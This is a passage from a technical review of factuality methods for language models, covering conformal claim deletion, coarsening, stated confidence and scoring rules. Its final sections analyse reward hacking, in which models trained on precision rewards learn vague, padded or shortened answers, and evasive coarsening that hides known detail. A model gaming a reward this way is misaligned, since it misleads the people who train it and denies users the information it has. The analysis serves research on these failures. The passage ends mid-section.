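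The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a technique that uses examples with known answers to limit how often a system will be wrong. For each answer that people have already checked, the system finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. Suppose there are 25 checked answers and the goal is for 80% of edited answers to contain nothing false. The system then uses the 21st lowest of the 25 thresholds. If a new question comes from the same source as those 25, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 26 positions among theirs, so the chosen threshold is strict enough in at least 21 cases out of 26, or about 81%.

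On biographies, this raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to about 80%, but it removed around half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points and the method removed about a quarter of the claims. GPT-4 is now an old model and each test used only 50 prompts, so the exact figures matter less than what the method removes.

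In one original answer, Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, was born on July 30, 1942, in Toronto. The edited version omits the date and place, although a coarser version could have kept the year if the model was sure of it. Another answer lists four people called John Estes, but its edited version describes only the blues guitarist. Everything left may be true, but a reader looking for the football player among the four would no longer learn that there was more than one John Estes.

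Mohri and Hashimoto's theory allows making a claim less specific instead of deleting it. They treat a statement as the set of all more specific statements that imply it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is correct because its set includes the true answer, Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. Making a statement less specific enlarges its set, so the same technique could be used to choose how specific an answer should be. However, their experiments only delete claims, which doesn't help when an answer consists of a single fact.

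### One claim for many possible answers

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) applies coarsening to such answers. All three had also worked on Core, which filters out trivial claims. Their procedure first draws 100 answers to a question from a small model, Llama 3 8B. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then lists the distinct answers, and the system counts how often each occurs.

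Next, the system builds a series of growing sets of answers. The first contains only the most frequent answer, and each later set adds the answers closest to those in the previous set. If the most frequent answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the system would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 occurred more often. Adding answers by frequency alone would produce scattered sets that are hard to describe.

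GPT-4o then writes a claim for each set that should fit every answer in the set and none of the others. Jiang and colleagues had to present the set as the beliefs of an agent that makes mistakes, because GPT-4o otherwise tended to ignore the false answers in it. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, the claims go from "Kiev / Kyiv" to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to the same phrase without "central or eastern".

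The last step is to choose the size of the set. The system tries different sizes on questions with known answers and accepts those for which a statistical test rules out an error rate above the target. This test doesn't assume that a larger set always gives a safer claim, which matters because GPT-4o's claims don't match their sets perfectly. In a manual check of 53 claims, precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.91, because some claims covered answers outside their set and some missed answers inside it.

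Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on SimpleQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The error rates stayed within the promised limits. They also compared the procedure with a system that declines the questions on which its samples agree least. On SimpleQA, the coarser answers were correct far more often than the answers this system gave.

That comparison isn't quite fair to systems that decline to answer, because it matches a system that declines, say, 60% of the questions with one whose claims cover 60% of the sampled answers, and these aren't equal losses of information. The judge also accepted any relevant reply that was consistent with the correct answer, however vague. Jiang and colleagues note that a small model could outperform GPT-4o on factuality just by answering less specifically. They therefore measured how informative the claims were too, and found that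 informativeness fell steadily as factuality rose. When they simply asked the small model to rewrite its answers until it was confident enough, it often went straight to claims that contained very little information.

The full procedure needs 100 samples and several calls to a stronger model for every question. A version that needs less computation uses Llama 3 8B, trained on 3,770 of the resulting rewrites, to edit the claims in biographies. The edited claims had higher factual precision, and the gain grew as the instructions required more certainty. But some rewrites gave almost no information, such as one in which a date of birth became "not a typical or common birthdate".

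It is hard to say what would make that claim false. This vagueness may arise because the system must describe whatever set of answers the model has produced. If the sampled dates are scattered across several years, no ordinary description covers all of them and excludes other dates. A system that moves through fixed steps, from day to year to decade, avoids this problem because each step has a clear meaning.

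### Coarsening a whole biography

Selective abstraction, the method of Goren and colleagues, uses such ladders to edit long answers. It has four stages, and the same model carries out all of them:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into claims.
3. It gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a ladder of coarser versions and scores those too. It then keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
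4. It combines the chosen versions into a new text.

For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe". If the model's confidence in the three versions is 70, 90 and 99, a threshold of 85 selects "born in Poland". Each version should follow from the one before it. In a manual check of 582 such steps, 96% were valid and seven were plainly wrong.

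Raising the threshold removes errors but also information. To compare methods across all thresholds, Goren and colleagues plot the share of unsupported claims against the share of information retained and measure the area under the curve. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, selective abstraction reduced the area by an average of 20.7% on the FActScore biography prompts and 13.2% on LongFact, with improvements for all five models on both sets.

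Much of that gain comes from rewriting doubtful claims, with or without a ladder. Compared with letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, using the ladder improved results by only 7.1% on biographies and 8.3% on LongFact. Still, editing a finished answer worked better than telling the model to answer at a level of detail that fitted its uncertainty. At the same level of information, those cautious answers had 12 percentage points more unsupported claims on biographies and 10 points more on LongFact.

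The table shows two of their examples, a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b and an account of the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak by gpt-oss-120b.

| Answer | Threshold | Unsupported claims | Information retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cukor | None | 70% | 100% |
| Cukor | 75 | 38% | 68% |
| Cukor | 98 | 17% | 18% |
| Marburg | None | 26% | 100% |
| Marburg | 90 | 14% | 83% |
| Marburg | 98 | 6% | 47% |

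The strictest Cukor biography says that he directed several films and that "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." The instructions for the fourth stage tell the model to leave out vague or obvious statements, but the model included this one. A sixth of the remaining claims still lacked support, although the model had rated its confidence in each of them above 98, so those ratings were much too high.

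Goren and colleagues therefore also offer a way to set the threshold from checked examples, much as Mohri and Hashimoto do. They aim to control the share of claims that are wrong, rather than the share of answers that contain an error. The proof assumes that claims are interchangeable draws, which is doubtful because claims about one person tend to be right or wrong together. In tests, the average error rate came close to the target when the checked examples were of the same kind as the new prompts. The method worked less well when they set the threshold on LongFact and applied it to biographies.

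They also tested whether the edited answers were more useful. Three runs of a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 100 pairs, each with an edited and an unedited answer to the same prompt, without knowing which was which. The model preferred the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and called 21 ties. One person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the model's majority verdict on 25, but one person's judgments are little direct evidence of what readers prefer. The model could also look facts up, so it could penalize errors that an ordinary reader would miss.

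The judges' preferences differed greatly between models. For GPT-5.2, they preferred the original answer in 12 pairs and the edited one in three. For the other four models, they preferred the edited answer in 55 pairs and the original in nine. GPT-5.2 made far fewer errors on biographies than the others, so editing had less to correct and mostly removed detail. A stronger model may therefore need a lower threshold or no editing.

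### Where deletion does almost as well

Huang and colleagues also edited answers from a strong model, GPT-5.4, and found that coarsening had only a small advantage over deletion. Their method, claim-level specificity control, writes one coarser version of each claim. A separate scorer estimates how well the evidence supports each version, and the system picks one or omits the claim. The table shows the results for 11,705 claims from answers to LongFact prompts. The last column gives their score with an error penalty of 1 and a weight of 0.6 for coarser claims.

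| Method | Claims kept | Precision | Specificity retained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| Rejecting whole answers | 7,365 | 0.983 | 0.629 | 0.607 |
| Deleting claims | 10,823 | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Coarsening or deleting | 11,085 | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.913 |
| Perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.936 |

Deletion gets most of the benefit because the system rarely makes a claim coarser. The published figures imply that only about 260 of the 11,085 claims it kept were coarser versions. The other 10,820 or so were unchanged, almost exactly the number that deletion keeps.

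Coarsening worked well where the system used it, since the evidence supported about 245 of the 260 coarsened claims. The result doesn't depend much on the weight of 0.6, because coarsening would beat deletion even if a coarser claim were worth only a tenth as much as the original.

The bigger limit is the shortage of supported alternatives. The evidence did not support about 900 of the original claims, and it supported a coarser version of only about 250 of these. Even a perfect editor would have had to delete the rest. Offering several increasingly coarse versions of each claim might save more of them. Goren and colleagues' models proposed about four coarser versions per claim on average, and most of those models made far more errors than GPT-5.4. These differences probably explain much of the larger gain that Goren and colleagues found, although the two groups measured it differently.

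Huang and colleagues chose their thresholds to give the highest score while keeping unsupported claims below 10% with 95% confidence. This limit can't have had much effect, because only 7.7% of the claims in the unedited answers lacked support. They note that their procedure doesn't give a full statistical guarantee, because they used the same data both to choose among many pairs of thresholds and to check the limit.

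### Training a model to stop at the year

Editing takes extra time, and a model might instead learn to give the right level of detail directly. Ellinger and Groh tried this with questions about when and where famous people were born and died. They drew 20 answers to each question from a model and looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared. If the days differed but the year was the same, they trained the model to give the year. If the answers agreed on nothing, they trained it to say "I don't know".

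The training includes no information about which of these shared values are correct. It only trains the model to state what it already generates consistently, so a mistake that it repeats every time will remain. For other subjects, the training used questions from GRANOLA-EQ and taught the model to give the most specific listed answer that it reliably scored higher than 20 wrong answers.

One comparison sets a fixed cap on detail for each model. It is hard to beat because the cap is chosen after seeing the test results, to give that model its best score. Capping the dates from Ministral 3 3B at the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. More than a third of its answers therefore had the right year but a day or month that didn't match the reference.

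Another comparison is DRAG (Decoding with Response Aggregation), which Yona and colleagues introduced along with GRANOLA-EQ. DRAG draws several answers and asks the model for the most specific reply consistent with all of them. The table gives average scores with an error penalty of 1.

| Model | Questions | Untrained | DRAG | Best fixed cap | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Dates | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
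| Ministral 3 3B | Dates | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.15 | **0.30** |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dates | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.29 | **0.38** |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dates | −0.03 | 0.20 | **0.30** | 0.16 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Places | −0.34 | −0.35 | −0.08 | **0.10** |
| Ministral 3 3B | Places | −0.12 | **0.17** | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Places | −0.19 | **0.18** | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Places | 0.19 | **0.20** | 0.19 | 0.17 |

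The three smaller models did better after training than with the best fixed cap, although LFM's advantage on dates was negligible. So they must have learned something more useful than answering every question less specifically. Gemma, the largest model, did worse after training than with the cap on both kinds of question, and its score on places was slightly lower than before training.

Part of the reason may be that training discouraged Gemma from declining to answer. On kinds of question it hadn't seen in training, the untrained model gave the better response in 1,103 cases. In 916 of these, the untrained model declined to answer and the trained one answered wrongly. Ellinger and Groh suggest that their rule of 16 samples out of 20, used for every model, may have encouraged answers despite disagreement. Instructing Gemma to give the most specific answer it could rely on worked better, raising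 its score on places to 0.33. The same instruction did little for the smaller models or made them worse.

DRAG did well on places but needed 20 samples for every answer, while a trained model answers once. It also depends on the model's ability to combine the samples, and LFM sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead. DRAG was less successful with long answers. When Goren and colleagues adapted it to biographies, its texts had 16 percentage points more unsupported claims than selective abstraction at the same level of information.

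### Telling honest coarsening from evasion

A reader who sees only "born in 1921" can't tell whether the model could have given the exact date. Like the traveler in Grice's example, they will probably assume it couldn't. Coarsening is evasive if the model could reliably have given the date, and honest otherwise.

The reader can ask the model for the exact day several times. If it gives the same correct day each time, its first answer could have been more specific. If the day changes between attempts, the model was right to give only the year. An evaluator could do this at scale by drawing 20 answers to each question, as Ellinger and Groh did to prepare their training data, and counting how often the model gave less detail than its samples agreed on.

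Another sign is where the vagueness occurs. Ellinger and Groh found that training made answers coarser more often on questions where the untrained model had been less confident. This held for all four models on three sets of questions, but the odds of a coarser answer were 11.3 times as high at low confidence as at high confidence in one case and 1.3 times as high in another. A model that was equally vague about everything would not show this pattern. The pattern describes a model's average behavior, so it can't show whether a particular answer is evasive.

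Coarsening can also mislead when the model is honestly uncertain. In one of Goren and colleagues' examples, the draft biography of the football player Darrius Heyward-Bey says he won the Biletnikoff Award for the best college receiver. The strictest version instead says that the award "highlights the level of competition he faced", which might lead a reader to think he won it or came close. Deleting the claim entirely would have been better.

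Goren and colleagues recommend telling users where a system has coarsened an answer. A small mark next to "1921" could show that the system had removed a day it wasn't sure of, so a reader who needed the day would know to look it up. This would be harder with a model trained to write the coarser answer directly, because there is no earlier draft to compare with its answer.

### What a guarantee of truth is worth

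Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee holds only because an empty answer counts as correct. If the threshold is high enough, the system deletes every claim, and an answer with no claims contains no false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the threshold may be so strict that answers become "uninformative or even empty".

The guarantee also holds however badly the system judges its claims, even if the scores are random numbers, which Mohri and Hashimoto include as one of their baselines. A system with random scores would have to delete many more claims to reach the same target. The guarantee is therefore no evidence that one system is better than another, which depends on how much useful information each retains at the same error rate.

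Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, argue that deletion often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful, especially when later claims depend on earlier ones. Their method draws several complete answers, scores each by multiplying the scores of its individual claims, and discards those that score too low. It then picks one of the remaining answers or abstains. On biographies and mathematics problems, its answers were more useful than those left by deletion at the same target error rate. But the guarantee still depends on being able to abstain, and an abstention still counts as factual. Multiplying the claim scores also tends to favor answers with fewer claims.

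Coarsening gives a model another way to avoid answering, one that is harder to detect. An empty answer is easy to notice and count, but a reply such as "not a typical or common birthdate" looks like an answer. The problem is worse outside factual questions. For a question about why a friend hadn't replied after an argument, selective abstraction with a threshold of 90 produced the suggestion that the friend "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state", which no evidence could contradict.

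In tests by Jiang and colleagues, answers were correct only about as often as the guarantee promised. They take this as a sign that the answers weren't trivially true, since trivial answers would be correct far more often. This is reasonable for the answers as a group, but some of them could still be trivial. For example, a system that promises 80% accuracy would meet that target exactly if half its answers were always true but told people nothing, and the other half were specific and 60% correct. People who received the specific answers would then face a 40% risk of error, twice what the guarantee implies.

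A better check would count an empty or nearly empty answer as a failure. Editing could then no longer guarantee whatever success rate someone chose, because removing doubtful details doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks. If a model knows something substantial about only 70% of the people in a test, no threshold can make 80% of its biographies both true and informative.

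## Stating confidence instead of removing detail

Deleting a doubtful claim or making it vaguer can remove correct detail. A model that is 60% sure of a chemist's birthday could instead give the date and say it is 60% sure. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) favor this approach in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*. They want models to always answer and state their uncertainty in words, so that readers get the detail and can decide whether to rely on it. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, so a score has to reward models for reporting it honestly.

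### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If a model states probability x, the penalty is (1 − x)² when the claim is true and x² when it is false. For example, if a model is 75% sure of a chemist's birthday and states that probability, the penalty is 0.0625 if the date is right and 0.5625 if it is wrong.

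| Stated confidence | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 | **0.19** |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The honest report does best. This holds for any real probability p, because the expected penalty works out as

(x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is zero only when x equals p, and the second part doesn't depend on x. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that always answers 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 on every claim. A model that is always certain and is right three quarters of the time gets the same penalty on average.

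Some natural-looking scores fail this test, such as the plain distance between the stated probability and the truth, which Levinstein (2017) considers in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. Suppose one ball is drawn at random from an urn with a red, a green and a blue ball. Whichever ball comes out, someone who gives each color a probability of 1/3 has a total penalty of 4/3, while someone who gives each color 0 has a total penalty of only 1. In the birthday example, plain distance would reward the model for claiming to be certain.

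For numerical answers given as ranges, the interval score is

penalty = width + (2/α) × the distance by which the range misses the truth.

Here α is the share of ranges that may miss, so it is 0.1 for a 90% range. Raising the top of such a range by one unit adds 1 to the width but reduces the penalty for a miss by 20 if the truth lies above the new top. This improves the expected score when the chance of a higher value is above 5%. The same holds at the bottom, so the best range leaves out 5% of the probability at each end.

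In the experiment on estimates described earlier, most people preferred "165 to 185" to "40 to 300" for the number of United Nations members, which is 193. If both were 90% ranges, the interval score would also favor the narrow range, with a total penalty of 180 against 260 for the wide one. If both were 95% ranges, the penalty for a miss would double, and the wide range would score better, with a total penalty of 260 against 340.

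### What makes a degree of confidence accurate

Levi held that a judgment of probability is neither true nor false, so it isn't obvious what it means for one to be accurate. In accuracy-first epistemology, a degree of confidence in a claim is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if it is false. Philosophers who take this approach hold that accuracy is the only thing that makes beliefs good as beliefs, and they try to derive the other rules of rational belief from this.

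Their best-known result concerns incoherent confidence, which breaks the laws of probability. Someone who is 60% sure that the chemist was born in Lyon and 60% sure that she wasn't has a total Brier penalty of 0.52 wherever she was born. Putting 50% on each would reduce it to 0.50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general theorem that, under any continuous, strictly proper score, incoherent probabilities do worse than some coherent set however the facts turn out.

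This argument depends on a proper score, and Levinstein doubts that accuracy alone can justify one, so he appeals to decisions instead. Suppose a reader will act on a claim if its stated probability x is above some threshold t, and the loss is t for acting on a falsehood and 1 − t for failing to act on a truth. If every threshold is equally likely, the average loss is x²/2 for a false claim and (1 − x)²/2 for a true one, exactly half the Brier penalty. The Brier score therefore suits a writer who has no idea what readers will do with a claim. For drug doses, where readers need to be nearly certain, a better score would give more weight to high thresholds. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question, which is the special case of a single known decision.

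In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) offers a simpler account that avoids most of the mathematics. On this view, degrees of confidence are accurate insofar as they license true guesses. For example, someone who is 75% confident that the path home is to the left should guess "left" if forced to choose between left and right. Only choices between a truth and a falsehood count, since any guess is correct when both options are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Gabrielle Kerbel that connects this account with the scores above: averaging the quality of a person's guesses over a large range of forced choices produces a strictly proper score.

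Horowitz deliberately leaves out informativeness. Her guessers choose between two given options and aim only at truth, so they never have to decide whether to say "Yale" or "Yale or Harvard."

### Choosing easy questions

Proper scores leave it out too, because they compare different degrees of confidence in the same claims. Philosophers define strict propriety for a fixed "agenda", their term for the set of claims on which a person has an opinion, but the writer of a long answer chooses the agenda.

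Even an honest writer can exploit this. A claim that is 57.5% likely has an expected Brier penalty of about 0.24, while a certain claim has a penalty of 0. In the earlier example, the writer of the detailed biography was 95% sure of 12 claims and 57.5% sure of eight. If the writer states these probabilities honestly, the expected average penalty is about 0.13. The vague biography, whose 20 claims are all certain, scores 0. Adding 24 certain filler claims to the detailed biography would reduce its average penalty to about 0.06. Summing the penalties instead of averaging them would remove the reward for filler, but an empty answer would then also score 0.

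Horowitz's restriction doesn't help here, because it still allows questions that everyone gets right. One of her examples is a choice between "the moon is made of green cheese" and "an apple is a fruit", which counts because one option is true and the other false.

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the model choose the questions. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on set factual questions, with a reward of 2x − x² for a correct answer given with confidence x and −x² for a wrong one. This is the Brier score with one point added for being correct. A model that reports its real probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p², so the reward favors both knowing the answer and reporting confidence honestly.

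Before training, the model's Brier score was 0.504, twice as bad as if it had always stated 50% confidence. Training reduced it to 0.166, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 36% would have scored about 0.23, so the model had learned to tell its better answers from its worse ones. The share of its errors made with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Like right-or-wrong grading, this reward would favor vagueness if the judge accepted coarse answers.

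### Scoring a text by its readers' forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) scored long answers using trivia questions with known answers. They asked a model to write a paragraph on a question's subject, and a reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer. This is also a strictly proper score, and its penalty for being certain and wrong is unlimited.

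The researchers started with Llama 2 7B, a small, older model. They sampled many paragraphs from it and had a stronger model merge them into a summary with statements of confidence. If 90% of the samples named one band and 5% named another, the summary would reflect those shares. Llama 2 learned to write such summaries, then practiced with a second model acting as the reader.

Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts with the trained model than with a version trained only to be correct, and its accuracy was as good or better. Band and colleagues measured calibration by grouping forecasts with similar confidence and comparing that confidence with the share that were right. They point out that a model could look perfectly calibrated on this measure by always stating its average accuracy, but theirs used a wide range of confidence levels.

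Under this scheme, filler doesn't raise the score unless it helps the reader answer the question. A vague paragraph raises it only a little, because a reader who learns only that a band was British must still spread the probability over many bands. The score therefore rewards content without measuring it separately, but the score's usefulness depends on whether the questions resemble what readers want to know.

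The answers were vague again when Band and colleagues tested biographies and scored the claims the model chose to make. Even the version trained only to write the summaries was more accurate than the model trained for correctness. The researchers attribute this to a higher share of less precise claims. In one sample, about the South African racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model writes "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". It uses "certain" only for the claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars.

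*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. The reward, also logarithmic, includes a term for informativeness so that the model keeps giving useful information. The paper tested Llama-3-8B on fixed texts, where it could not choose easy claims. On biographies its Brier score was 0.085, better than the 0.200 for LUQ, an earlier method that compares several sampled answers. But the two methods ranked sentences from doubtful to reliable almost equally well, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.64, so most of the gain came from putting the scores on the right scale. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster.

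### Matching words to the model's own confidence

Some researchers compare a model's wording with its own uncertainty instead of with the facts. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, argue that a model that is equally likely to give either of two contradictory answers should hedge. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, use their measure, which for one answer is

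faithfulness = 1 − the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

A judge model rates how decisively the answer states each claim, from 0 to 1. Confidence in a claim is the share of 20 further answers that agree with it. If half of them agree, the claim should sound about half certain.

Across 16 models and 10 sets of questions, average faithfulness was between 0.36 and 0.54 when nobody asked the models to express uncertainty. A model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5, because the average gives equal weight to each level of confidence. Liu and colleagues added instructions that described the model as good at judging its own certainty and gave examples of hedges. This raised the averages by up to 0.30. In 83% of cases, human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a plain request to express uncertainty.

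Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, went further by training models. The model first learns to give a confidence score for each sentence, with a larger reward if it also predicts how faithful its scores are. Another model then rewrites the text to express the scores as hedges. The table gives average faithfulness across 10 sets of questions, using a revised version of the measure.

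| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Request to express uncertainty | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith instructions | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the added reward, as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With the added reward, as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness with the MetaFaith instructions, below both trained models, but it answered 69% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for the trained Llama and 57% for the trained Qwen. A higher faithfulness score therefore does not mean more correct answers. A model that repeats the same misconception in every sample gets a full score if it states the misconception without hedging. The measure also does not account for how informative an answer is, so a vague biography would be perfectly faithful if the model were confident in every claim.

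### What happens to a hedge

People also disagree about what hedges mean. Liu, Yona and colleagues note that the use of hedges varies between cultures and languages, and their judge model's ratings of decisiveness had a correlation of only about 0.67 with people's. Models can be inconsistent as well. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists phrases GPT-4o used on science questions, linking "almost certain" with a probability of 0.68, "I think" with 0.71 and "pretty sure" with 1.00. All the listed figures are multiples of 1/31, so many of the phrases probably occurred in only a few answers, and their exact order means little. Percentages avoid the problem. Band and colleagues, whose model often used percentages, leave the question of how readers interpret less definite wording to future work.

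A hedge may also leave it unclear which detail is in doubt, as in Ellinger and Groh's example of "probably March 10, 1879". A single confidence number per sentence has the same weakness, since a sentence often mixes supported and unsupported claims. To locate doubt more precisely, Guo and colleagues trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning wherever it was unsure of a fact, penalizing unmarked errors more than marked ones. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, leaving about two fifths unmarked.

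Most factuality metrics would not measure these improvements. When a scorer splits "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" into claims, it may drop "possibly" and record only that Obama was born in 1961. If the date were wrong, the hedged version would then lower the score as much as a flat assertion, and hedging the eight doubtful claims in the detailed biography would leave its precision at 0.80. If the scorer keeps "possibly", the claim becomes almost impossible to disprove. The MetaFaith procedure avoids both problems by extracting the claim without its hedge and separately rating how firmly it was worded. A factuality metric could do the same and apply the Brier score to the result.

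### A firm year and a tentative day

Hedging and coarsening work better together. Jiang and colleagues' Conformal Linguistic Calibration treats a coarser claim as a way to express uncertainty, but a writer can also add the doubtful detail with a hedge. "She was born in 1921, probably on March 5" shows which part is uncertain.

Band and colleagues' logarithmic score can measure the benefit. Suppose the question asks for the chemist's date of birth, which could be any of about 36,500 days in the twentieth century. The model is certain of the year and 60% sure of the day. Suppose also that readers believe the text and spread any remaining probability evenly over the days it does not rule out. With logarithms in base 2, the penalty is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions still needed to find the date.

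| Text | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.2 |
| "Born in 1921" | 8.5 |
| "Born on March 5, 1921" | Unlimited |
| "60% likely to have been born on March 5, 1921" | 7.0 |
| "Born in 1921, with a 60% chance that it was March 5" | 4.4 |

The hedge on the full date gets a larger penalty than the combined version because readers can't tell that the year is certain, so they spread the other 40% over the whole century. If the combined version used "probably" and readers took it to mean 90%, its penalty would rise only to 4.8, still well below the penalty for the year alone. That misunderstanding could matter more to someone who needed to be 90% sure before acting on the date.

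Adding a guess with honestly stated confidence never makes the expected penalty worse, so this score alone would encourage a model to add every guess it could think of. Most of these guesses would barely improve the score. If the model were only 1% sure of the day, for example, mentioning it would improve the score by less than 0.01. A small length penalty would be enough to keep such guesses out.

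## What models learn when these scores become rewards

A flawed metric does limited harm when researchers only use it to compare finished models. A model that happens to write short answers may rank too high, but the ranking doesn't change how it writes. When the same metric becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the model raises its score in some way by chance, it can learn to do so regularly. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its training score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure.

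Many recent methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one and subtracts the group's average. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the four biographies of the chemist form one group and the reward is factual precision. The average is 0.925, so the short and vague answers each get +0.075, the padded one gets −0.025 and the detailed one gets −0.125. One training step therefore makes the most useful answer less likely, and a training run can have thousands of steps.

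### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent this. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. They also point out that a model could answer every question with the same Wikipedia article and score very well for both precision and detail.

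Their reward has three terms. With S supported claims out of T, as judged by VeriScore,

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μR.

R is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one written by the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The 1 in the first denominator avoids dividing by zero, but it also lowers the score of very short answers. One true claim earns 0.50, three earn 0.75 and 20 earn 0.95. The table applies the reward to the four biographies, leaving out the relevance term.

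| Answer | Factual precision | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Short | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Vague | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| Padded | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.24 |

The short answer drops to last place, but the vague one stays first. The relevance term can't change that at μ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments. Even if the judge preferred only the detailed answer, that answer's reward with λ = 0 would rise to 0.86, still below the rewards for the vague and padded answers.

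Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts. They then trained it with the reward. The next table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
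|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The published gains of 23.1 points in precision and 23% in detail come from the version of the reward that combines precision and relevance, with no separate term for detail. Rewarding precision alone already raised the number of supported claims, probably because of the 1 in the denominator. The first stage of training had reduced that number to 17.5 while raising precision by 10.9 points, nearly half the total gain in precision.

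The version trained for precision and detail shows the clearest sign of reward hacking. It has the highest precision and more supported claims than all but one of the others, so a developer who looked only at VeriScore's results would probably have chosen it. Yet the judge preferred its answers least often. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%, but raising λ to 0.1 pushed it below 50% again.

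They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. It reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. They used only pairs of similar length because the more factual answer is usually shorter, and the model would otherwise have learned to write less.

No people checked these results. On four of the six sets of prompts, the best version's win rate was within three points of 50%, which suggests that training didn't make the answers worse overall but doesn't show that it made them much better. VeriScore provided both the reward and the final scores, although different models ran it in training and in testing.

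### How a strict reward shortens answers

The evidence for brevity is more direct. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a long answer 1 point if all its claims had support and 0 otherwise. It subtracted up to 0.2 for little detail and up to 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text.

The penalty for giving little detail is too small to outweigh the first rule. In the earlier example, where each claim had a 98% chance of passing, an answer with three claims would average 0.74 even after the full deduction for lack of detail, compared with 0.67 for one with 20 claims.

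The trained models wrote much less. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B when the reward also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

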